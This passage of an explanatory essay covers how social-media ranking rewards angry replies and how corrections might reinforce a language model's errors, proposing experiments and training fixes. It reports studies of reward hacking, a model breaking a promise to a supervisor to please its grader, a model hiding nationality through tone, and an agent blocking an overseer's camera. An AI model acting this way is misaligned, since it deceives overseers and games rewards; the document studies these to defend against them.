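where each w is a weight and each P is the predicted probability of an action by this viewer. Social Media Today lists the main weights from a Business Insider reporter's analysis. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and copying the link 20. The negative weights are −31 for blocking the author, −43 for "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for a report. The list has a single weight for replies, whether they thank the author or call the author a liar.

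Suppose a viewer follows two accounts. One posts an accurate explanation of a vaccine, which the viewer may well like but has no reason to answer. The other posts a false claim about the same vaccine, and the viewer has often argued with such claims before. With invented probabilities and X's published weights, the scores might be:

| Action | Weight | Chance, accurate post | Points | Chance, false post | Points |
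|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Not interested | −43 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.035 | | 0.089 |

The false post ranks higher because the viewer is likely to correct it. The penalties from the two buttons offset a little under half of what the replies add. If the chance of the viewer reporting the false post rose from one in 10,000 to about one in 3,000, the accurate post would rank first. More generally, predicted reports cancel out predicted replies once a report is at least one forty-seventh as likely as a reply.

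*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Rare actions also need large weights to make any difference to the total. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as many people claimed after the release because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. For the same reasons, a weight ten times as large doesn't mean that X considers a reply ten times as valuable as a like.

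A hundred angry corrections therefore add nothing to the sum directly. They affect ranking indirectly, because the model uses people's past behaviour to predict what they will reply to. If someone spends an evening correcting false claims about vaccines, the model may predict that they will reply to the next one.

### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook had a version of this problem several years earlier. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) recounts that in 2016 the company let users react to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. In 2018, after a decline in engagement, Facebook redesigned its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the point values from the Wall Street Journal: a like was worth 1 point, a reaction 5, and a significant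 comment 30, with multipliers that depended partly on how the two people were connected.

Without the multipliers, an accurate post with 100 likes would earn 100 points. A false post with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long corrections would earn 410 points (10 + 100 + 300).

Facebook gave its five new reactions, including anger, five times the value of a like because choosing one took an extra step and suggested a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that people could use the reactions to show dislike. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post's headline made the policy sound like a bonus for anger, when all five reactions had the same extra weight. That is a fair objection to the headline, but each angry reaction still counted five times as much as a like, even on a post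 that mostly made people angry.

An angry face isn't always criticism of the post. A reader who presses it under a story about a cruel landlord is probably angry at the landlord and glad to have read the story. The extra points therefore went to posts that made readers angry at either the author or someone else.

Facebook's researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news, as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports. Less of this material spread when the company reduced the weight of the angry reaction in its ranking, and the company later cut that weight to zero. Surveys also showed that users disliked seeing the angry face on their own posts.

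The reduction is better evidence than the correlation, because the company changed the weight and saw a result. It still doesn't show how much of the anger was aimed at the posts. In the example, the false post still has 310 points without the angry faces, more than three times the accurate post's total, because the written corrections count for more than the faces did.

Facebook also penalized some posts, but the penalty had little effect on posts with extremely high scores, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, because a post could collect an unlimited number of points.

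A 2019 report summarised by Nieman Lab found that the redesign pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Facebook put together the first version in just over a month, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA. A spokeswoman replied that the company relied on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch. She also said the redesign wasn't a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts.

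### Replies on Twitter and X

Twitter published a ranking formula in 2023 that gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Predicted negative feedback counted heavily against a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this because users could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes a January 2026 release in which blocks, mutes, reports and "not interested" again counted against a post.

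Twitter and X have therefore always treated some criticism as a penalty. But Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, has confirmed that critical replies had the opposite effect. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said the system's prediction of replies was the largest contributor to the ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response) that people saw.

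Bier said that this was no longer true. He said that in July 2026 the company had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He didn't say how the company measured the fall. In the published code, the boost adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which quadruples the weight.

The boost helps friends' posts compete with strangers' posts, but an angry reply still doesn't lower a post's score. In the vaccine example, suppose the accurate post comes from a mutual friend and the false one from a stranger. The friend's post now scores 0.065, and the stranger's scores 0.066 after the system applies its 0.75 multiplier for strangers. The scores are almost equal, whereas previously the false post would have been well ahead. If the false post comes from a friend, however, its score rises to about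 0.54, because the system boosts a predicted argument with a friend as much as a predicted chat.

In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that the effect on users' feeds is uncertain. Reading time doesn't distinguish interest from annoyance very well either. The August code already adds 0.004 for every second the model expects a viewer to spend on a post. At that weight, ten extra seconds spent on a false claim while composing a reply would add 0.04, more than the accurate post's original score. In the real system, the comparison also depends on how the model scales its predictions.

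Outsiders may be able to check some of these effects. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted by Slashdot that people can run the ranker outside the company. In principle, they could compare how it scores the same post for two viewers who differ only in how often they have argued with similar posts.

### Two audits

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order.

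The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall (0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones (−0.18).

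Because both feeds came from the same user at the same time, these differences are due to the ranking rather than to whom people follow. But criticism may not be the cause. An angry tweet could rank highly because opponents argue with it or because supporters like and repost it, and the audit didn't separate these reactions.

Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, which made the feed less angry and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So the reordering mostly removed the hostile posts that users would have been inclined to argue with. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to reorder, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result.

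A later audit looked at replies more directly. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about their values in September and October 2024, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They used a list of 19 values, including caring, tradition and concern for nature. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones.

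Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking made more prominent. The researchers compared this with what people did on the site:

| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People evidently liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies had little to do with agreement. If X learns heavily from replies, it may show Democrats more posts they object to, and they may then object to those too. Epstein and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the larger mismatch among Democrats (−0.23, against −0.04 for Republicans). In a repeat of the study, the mismatch remained only among Democrats.

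The link to replies is much less certain than the mismatch. The researchers analysed 961 actions, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They measured the values in the original posts, not whether the replies were critical. A mixture of friendly and hostile replies might produce the correlation of −0.07. The researchers note that no experiment has yet tested the suggested loop.

Bier's statement partly fills this gap, since he had access to the company's own data. It is stronger evidence than either audit that angry replies raised the visibility of some posts, but he made it on social media without giving numbers, so outsiders can't check it.

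### Buttons for disapproval

A user who is tired of false vaccine claims can press "not interested" instead of replying. On X, this should lower the scores of similar posts in that user's feed, as long as the model learns from it. Social Media Today says the penalties are specific to the viewer, so one person's disapproval doesn't necessarily reduce a post's reach among others. It adds that divisive posts can still attract more responses, but they risk heavy penalties among people who are likely to report or block the author.

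The main difficulty with these buttons is that people seldom press them. Milli and colleagues explain that platforms have far less data from surveys and controls such as "show less" than from ordinary engagement, which makes disapproval harder to predict. They also cite research in which users often struggled to get recommendations that matched their stated preferences, even when they had controls. In the vaccine example, the predicted chance of a press was only one in 1,000, so even a weight of −43 took away less than a third of what the replies added.

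Companies can instead ask people directly. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can improve user retention. In an experiment that Milli and colleagues cite, moving posts hostile to political opponents further down a Twitter feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared. These findings suggest that a platform can reward arguments less without necessarily losing users, but companies that sell advertising may still be reluctant to risk people spending less time on the site.

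### When the author learns from the reaction

A ranking system changes which posts people see, and the reactions to a post may also change what its author writes next. This second effect is closer to the example of the child who throws toys, because the author is a person and may enjoy the attention.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* tested whether a reward-learning model can predict how people post, and found that it could in four large sets of online data. In an experiment, the researchers changed the rate of social rewards, which changed how long people waited before posting again. The experiment shows that social rewards affect when people post, but not whether a hostile reply can be one of those rewards.

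Brady and colleagues (2021) found that approval increased expressions of outrage. Outrage can therefore grow through positive reinforcement even when nobody criticises it.

The best-known evidence on disapproval comes from *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014), which studied comments on the news sites CNN, Breitbart, IGN (gaming) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment). The data covered 42 million comments and about 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013.

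People who write bad comments tend to get down-votes and then write more bad comments, so following them would show little about the effect of the votes. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict a comment's share of up-votes from its words alone. They paired commenters who had similar histories and whose comments had nearly the same predicted share but received very different votes. They found 35,640 such pairs on CNN. They then examined each commenter's next three comments.

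The quality of authors' writing fell after poor votes and didn't change consistently after good ones. In a similar comparison, authors who got poor votes went on to write 30% more often than before, while those who got good votes wrote 20% more often and those who got no votes wrote about 15% less often. Authors with poor votes were also more likely to stay on the site than those with good votes, and they began to downvote other people more.

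Cheng and colleagues describe this as the opposite of what operant conditioning predicts, but that is true only if a down-vote is a punisher by definition. By Skinner's test, a down-vote that makes people comment more is a reinforcer. The results resemble behaviour maintained by attention, since people commented more after either kind of vote and less after receiving none. The researchers suggest that communities might do better to ignore bad comments, as the Dublin teacher ignored shouting.

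But nobody assigned the votes at random. Someone in a heated argument may get down-votes and then write ten more comments regardless of them. Cheng and colleagues reply that the effects last too long for such arguments to explain them. Their program's predictions also correlated only weakly with actual votes (0.22), so paired comments may have differed in ways that readers noticed but the program didn't detect. A comment may have received no votes because the discussion was ending, which would also explain why its author wrote less afterwards.

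"Poor votes" is a relative term here as well. The researchers counted a comment as negatively evaluated if its share of up-votes was in the lowest quarter for that site. The cutoff was 73% up-votes on CNN and 96% on Breitbart, so nearly everyone who voted on some of the negatively evaluated Breitbart comments approved of them. The study is good evidence that people tend to write more and worse comments after less favourable votes, but weaker evidence that condemnation causes them to do so.

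On a modern platform, it is even harder to tell which reaction an author has learned from. An angry post might draw 500 rebukes from opponents and 500 likes from supporters, and either reaction could lead the author to write another. If the ranking system also learns to predict rebukes and shows similar posts to more people, the rebukes could bring the author more likes from supporters. The author might then write more of these posts without reading any of the rebukes.

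## How could one test whether correction is reinforcing a model's behaviour?

Researchers could isolate the effect of correction on a language model by training copies of it under different conditions, in a version of the functional analysis that clinicians use with people. The effect is harder to isolate on social media, where the author of a post receives likes and rebukes together.

No published study appears to have tested this with a language model. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) borrows from the psychology of conditioning. One of its tasks pairs a cue phrase with a user's complaints about long answers, then checks whether the model keeps later answers short. A model passes by doing what the user wanted, so the task can't detect criticism that makes an error more common. The design below is a proposal with invented figures.

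### Three copies of one chatbot

Suppose the repair chatbot leaves out the valve in 30% of its answers. Researchers make three copies and train them on the same questions with the same algorithm:

- In the contingent copy's training, a program acting as overseer writes "Please check that again" after 90% of the answers that leave out the valve, and after no others.
- The noncontingent copy gets the same message equally often, but at moments that don't depend on its answers.
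- The third copy never gets the message.

All three copies receive a task reward of 1 for a complete answer and 0.8 for one without the valve. The researchers also keep the rest of the company's reward, which in this example adds 0.3 for every message from a user. Without this addition, the correction could not affect the weights. The experiment therefore tests a model together with its training method, and the result might not hold for the same model under another reward.

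| Copy | Average reward, complete answer | Average reward, no valve | Expected change in omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 1.00 | 1.07 | More |
| Noncontingent | 1.08 | 0.88 | Fewer |
| Never corrected | 1.00 | 0.80 | Fewer |

The number of corrections the contingent copy receives changes as its behaviour changes. The researchers can keep the rates equal by yoking the copies, so that a correction to the contingent copy on question 412 also goes to the noncontingent copy on question 412. The message has to make sense after any answer, so it doesn't mention the valve. A fourth copy could get a remark about the weather after each omission, as Fisher's boy did after misbehaving. If this copy left out the valve as often as the contingent copy, any reply would be enough to reinforce the omission.

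*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested yoked copies of a small language model, though with rewards instead of corrections. The copies played a text game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually got a reward for choosing B and then A, and its twin got the same rewards whatever it chose. Over eight pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards made the rewarded choice in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and their twins made it in 634. Psychologists had used the same design with pairs of dogs, which, unlike copies of a model, differ from the start.

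### Presence, absence and reversal

In half of the training conversations, researchers could add a line to the prompt saying that a reviewer is reading, and have the program send corrections only in those conversations. After training, they would count omissions with and without the line. If the contingent copy left out the valve mainly when the line was present, it would have learned to err where errors bring corrections. If it left out the valve equally often in both cases, the habit would have spread to conversations where omissions brought no corrections.

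The researchers would then swap the conditions of the contingent and noncontingent copies and continue training. If correction was reinforcing the omissions, they should become rarer in the originally contingent copy and more common in the other. *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* describes the same logic in behaviour analysis, where each person serves as their own control.

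The swap has to come before either copy stops making the error, because the overseer can't correct an error the copy no longer makes. The two copies may also change at different speeds after the swap, so the direction of the change is better evidence than its speed. In Schulz's experiment, the copies that had controlled their rewards later learned a new task faster than their twins in all eight pairs.

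Before the swap, the results could look like this:

| Errors, contingent copy | Errors, noncontingent copy | Errors, never corrected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Fewer | Fewer | Correction reinforces the errors |
| More | More | Fewer | Corrections cause errors whatever they follow |
| More | More | More | Something else in the training causes errors, such as a reward for brevity |
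| Far fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Correction works as intended |
| Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Correction has little effect on the reward |

Training is partly random, so the test needs more than one pair of copies. If correction made no difference, the probability that eight independent pairs would all differ in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or about 0.8%.

### Other explanations

The noncontingent copy, which is corrected at arbitrary moments, is not a neutral baseline, because corrections in this example bring extra reward and random rewards can change a model considerably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports a clear gain for this model, but found that random rewards had little effect on a Llama model or harmed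 it.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems during earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests instead that the prompt can already bring out useful behaviour, and that some of the random updates then strengthen it. Either way, the experiment needs the copy that never gets corrections and should use more than one family of models.

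Corrections can also prompt behaviour without reinforcing it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study in which three-month-old babies made sounds about as often when adults responded to them whether or not they had just made a sound as when adults responded only to the sounds. The attention itself may have prompted the babies to make sounds. A correction to a chatbot stays in its input for the rest of the conversation and might change later answers in a similar way. The researchers should therefore count only the first answer in each new conversation.

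Poor learning is harder to exclude, because a badly trained copy also makes many errors. Suppose the chatbot forgets to list the tools about as often as it forgets the valve, and the overseer corrects only the missing valve. If the copy is learning badly, both omissions should stay common. If correction is reinforcing errors, the missing valve should become more common than the missing tools. In other sets of copies, the overseer could correct only the missing tools. The HACO study, in which a car drove at the edge of the road, included no such comparison, noncontingent condition or reversal.

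Some errors come from exploration, when the algorithm samples unusual answers and observes their rewards. These errors should appear in every copy of the model and become rarer as training continues. The researchers could reduce them further by scoring each copy's most probable answer instead of a randomly sampled one.

If training includes the overseer's messages as text to predict, a copy of the chatbot may also start writing "Please check that again" itself, and a poorly designed scoring program might count this as a fault. Developers can leave those messages out of the training update and judge an answer only by whether it tells the user to close the valve.

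Overseers comment more on worse work, so in ordinary records corrections and errors occur together even when the corrections help. Clinicians have the same problem when they observe behaviour without experimenting. *Sensory Processing Profiles and Observed Behaviour* cites a comparison in which attention was the most frequent consequence of problem behaviour for eight people, but experiments confirmed that attention maintained the behaviour for only two of them. The proposed overseer avoids this problem by following a fixed rule and using the same words each time.

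### Drawing the incentive

All this training is expensive, and developers can first check on paper whether drawing a correction could raise the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a causal influence diagram for this. It shows an agent's decision, the utility the agent is supposed to maximise, and the things in between, with arrows from causes to effects. For one question to the repair chatbot, the arrows are:

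- question → answer
- answer → task score → reward
- answer → correction → message count → reward

In the diagram, the answer is the decision and the reward is the utility. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the utility. The last line is such a chain through the correction, so the model could have an incentive to control the correction.

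Whether the incentive exists depends on the reward values. Under contingent correction, the best answer leaves out the valve and earns 1.07 on average. If the overseer instead reacted to that answer as they would to a complete one, with silence, the average reward would fall to 0.80. The answer therefore gains 0.27 through the correction alone. Under noncontingent correction, the answer doesn't affect the overseer's reaction, so this gain is zero.

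The diagram doesn't show whether the agent gains by causing corrections or by avoiding them. If each correction subtracted 0.5 from the chatbot's reward instead of adding 0.3, the arrows would be identical, but the best policy would be to include the valve. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows can't show how strong an incentive is compared with others, and that developers must know the causal relationships beforehand.

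A training algorithm may also ignore some of the causal links in the environment. Langlois and Everitt therefore diagram the causal structure under which the algorithm optimises, which can differ from the environment's. Two chatbots with the same users and the same reward might need different diagrams because their developers assign credit differently.

### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, test how an algorithm responds to an existing incentive. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. Their tests are tiny tasks in which a learner can improve its later performance by changing its own future inputs, and it passes if it doesn't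 do so.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next step. In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and training should maximise only the current reward. With an error in place of cooperation, and a correction that helps on the next question, the second test's rewards become:

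| | Previous answer was right | Previous answer was wrong and drew a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer now | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answer now | −1 | 0 |

A wrong answer always lowers the current reward by 0.5, and the correction raises the next reward by 1. A learner that is always right averages a reward of −0.5, while one that is always wrong averages 0. If the algorithm considers only the current reward, the learner should answer correctly.

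Plain learning algorithms almost always passed Krueger and colleagues' tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. A company that tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever gets the most messages selects in much the same way, so it could favour a version that provokes corrections even if the training algorithm gives no credit for them.

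Q-learning also failed in three of five runs of the dilemma, without any selection between learners. An agent that cooperated on one step had usually cooperated on the step before, which raised its current reward. The algorithm wrongly attributed that increase to the current action. A learner that errs repeatedly could likewise attribute the help brought by an earlier error to its latest one.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step, so that a different learner gets any later benefit from its action. This reduced failures to nearly the level of the plain algorithms in both tests. But with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy also worked poorly in a simulation of news recommendations, where selection had made the recommenders more accurate but also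 changed users' interests more.

Passing would be some reassurance that an algorithm handles this kind of incentive well, but the tasks are far simpler than a conversation. A large language model might provoke corrections in ways that these learners can't.

### Habit or reward-seeking?

Even if correction turned out to reinforce omissions, the chatbot might be leaving out the valve only from habit, or because it has learned what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for the second possibility, which they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change its behaviour.

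One test is to train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they should behave differently on the same task.

The documents need to describe authorities that want opposing things, because in early trials with documents about only one authority, models tended to infer that the others agreed with it. A model that did what the grader wanted might therefore have been trying to please its users.

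Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The preference for what the grader rewarded also grew during training on harmless matters of coding style.

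Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two models in ways that led them to cheat on coding tests. Both also followed the grader more than the original models did. The average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and did the opposite. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they might be under evaluation, but notes that they may sometimes be aware of it without saying so. A line about a reviewer could also make the repair chatbot suspect a test, which is a reason to vary the line's wording and place it among other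 routine details.

Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to corrections. One copy of the model would get documents in which graders reward answers that draw corrections, while users want complete answers. The other copy's documents would swap these preferences. If the first copy left out the valve more often than the second, its beliefs about the grader would be influencing its omissions. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the omissions could be a habit that doesn't depend on such beliefs, or the documents might have failed to change what the model believes, a problem Højmark and colleagues warn about in their own work.

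## Which training designs keep correction from becoming a reward?

If a test showed that corrections were teaching the repair chatbot to leave out the valve, its developers would have to change the training. The obvious change is to penalize the model for every correction. That worked for some robots, but a fixed penalty also taught a simulated car to stay parked, and Composer learned to ask questions instead of making edits that might lower its reward. Other designs remove the reward a model can gain from an error without penalizing every correction.

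### Taking back the praise

Fido circled through the garden because the praise for walking up the path added up to more than the scolding for leaving it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced faults of this kind to the form of the extra rewards and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

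F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop through three situations earns

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

Without discounting, each potential in a loop is added once and subtracted once, so the extra reward sums to zero however long the loop is. With discounting, the sum may not be exactly zero. But an agent that starts in s collects a total extra reward of −Φ(s) whether it continues forever or stops in a situation with a potential of zero, so the extra reward can't make one course of action better than another.

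Suppose the house has a potential of 0, the tile beside the door −0.5, the tiles before it −1, −1.5 and −2, and every garden tile −2.5. Without discounting, Fido still earns 0.5 points for each correct step along the path. But he now loses 2 points instead of 0.5 when he steps from the door into the garden, so his points for the six-step loop add up to zero.

People scold a step according to how bad it looks, but under the formula, the scolding must cancel all the praise the dog can earn by walking up again. If Fido stepped straight back from the garden to the door, the formula would also require his owner to praise him four times as warmly as for an ordinary step.

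Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a bicycle loses 1 point for each step, gains a bonus of 3 for a step towards the goal, and gains 100 for reaching it. A step forward earns +2 and a step back earns −1, so without discounting, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If it also loses 3 points for each step back, the two steps total −2, the same as with no bonus. In 1998, researchers found that a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres when they rewarded it for heading towards its goal but didn't punish it for heading away.

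The model that planted errors in its chart programs exploited a similar gap, because it lost no reward for writing a bad first program. If the developers had given a reward of r₁, the first program's score, for the first program and r₂ − r₁ for the revision, the total would have been r₂, the revised program's score, however bad the first program was.

The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't correct a fault in the main reward, because the best behaviour is the same with and without the extra reward. If the main reward is a count of messages, a complaint still raises it. Shaping stops an agent from gaining by collecting praise in a loop, but it doesn't fix a task reward that the agent can earn more easily by being rescued.

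In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proved that these rewards have the same effect in Q-learning as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. A designer can therefore set the estimates once and give no extra reward. A bad choice of Φ can still make learning very slow, because an agent whose estimates start too low may take a long time to find the goal. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work on robots has used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

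### Judging each step by itself

TAMER avoids loops by ignoring later feedback altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, extend this idea to language models. Their agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must give it without seeing how things turned out. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

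Before any user replied, a reviewer would read the repair chatbot's answer and mark it down for leaving out the valve. The later complaint, apology and five-star rating would not affect that score.

This design also removes the incentive to misbehave to escape penalties. In the earlier example, an agent with 20 penalized steps left could avoid them by doing something forbidden, which would make the overseer stop the task. If only the current step counts, continuing and doing the forbidden thing both incur a 0.1 penalty, so any disapproval of the forbidden action makes it score worse than continuing.

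Farquhar and colleagues compared their method, MONA, with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, scoring points for correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that even a bad program would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

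In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

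The third task most closely resembles an overseer stepping in. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The myopic agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended. When the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all.

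None of the tasks included an overseer who corrected the agent, so they support the principle but don't test it on rescues. For rescues, the estimate has to leave out the overseer's own help. In the earlier example, an error followed by help was worth 0.855 and an unaided attempt only 0.6, so an overseer who honestly predicted the final result would approve of the error.

Farquhar and colleagues ran into a related problem when they based approval on results. They let a frozen copy of the model decide on each loan and approved of summaries that led the copy to the right answer. The model went back to hiding the nationality, because the copy also responded to the tone.

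Short-sighted training also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during the match and later turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the models of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those models' mistakes. MONA also can't stop a fault that takes a single step, such as flattering the user.

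Developers can get part of the benefit without making all of the training ignore later rewards. Kumar and colleagues credited each answer only with its own reward, and Q-OIL prevents the bonus for a takeover from rewarding the mistake before it.

### Feedback as a comparison

Another approach is to change how the algorithm interprets negative feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people online train a scripted virtual dog by giving it feedback from −50 to +50. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well. In the third round, it always took the passable route. People's average feedback on the first step of that round was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

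The step was the same each time, so people were apparently comparing it with what they had come to expect. The advantage measures roughly the same comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses a person's feedback directly as the advantage. Praise makes the action more likely and a scolding makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the feedback.

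Feedback can have the opposite of its intended effect in TAMER, because TAMER chooses actions by their predicted feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it stayed still, as they wanted. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward, so the reward was a punisher by Skinner's test. One reward was less than the robot had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving.

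The same arithmetic can turn a mild scolding into a reinforcer. Suppose Fido expects −4 for entering the garden and −3 for turning back. When he enters, his tired owner gives only −1. If the prediction moves halfway towards the new feedback, it rises to −2.5, and Fido now prefers entering the garden to turning back. In COACH, the −1 would make Fido less likely to enter the garden.

Advantages also have a property that prevents loops. Suppose the repair chatbot includes the valve in 80% of its answers, and a complete answer is worth 1 and an incomplete one 0. The average is 0.8, so a complete answer deserves +0.2 and an omission −0.8. Weighted by how often each occurs, the feedback comes to

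0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The chatbot then gains nothing by reaching a situation just for the praise. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH converges even when it applies feedback to earlier actions. The praise also shrinks as the chatbot improves. Once it includes the valve 99% of the time, a complete answer should get only +0.01.

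Most people are more generous than that, which makes it risky to apply feedback to earlier actions. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Ordinary praise and scolding lost 5% of their strength with each step back in time, but a special reward of +4 lost only 0.01%. If a trainer gave that reward for a recovery ten seconds after an error, the error would still receive about 97% of it, easily outweighing a scolding of −1. Giving up this long reach would have a drawback, because it was useful for teaching whole sequences.

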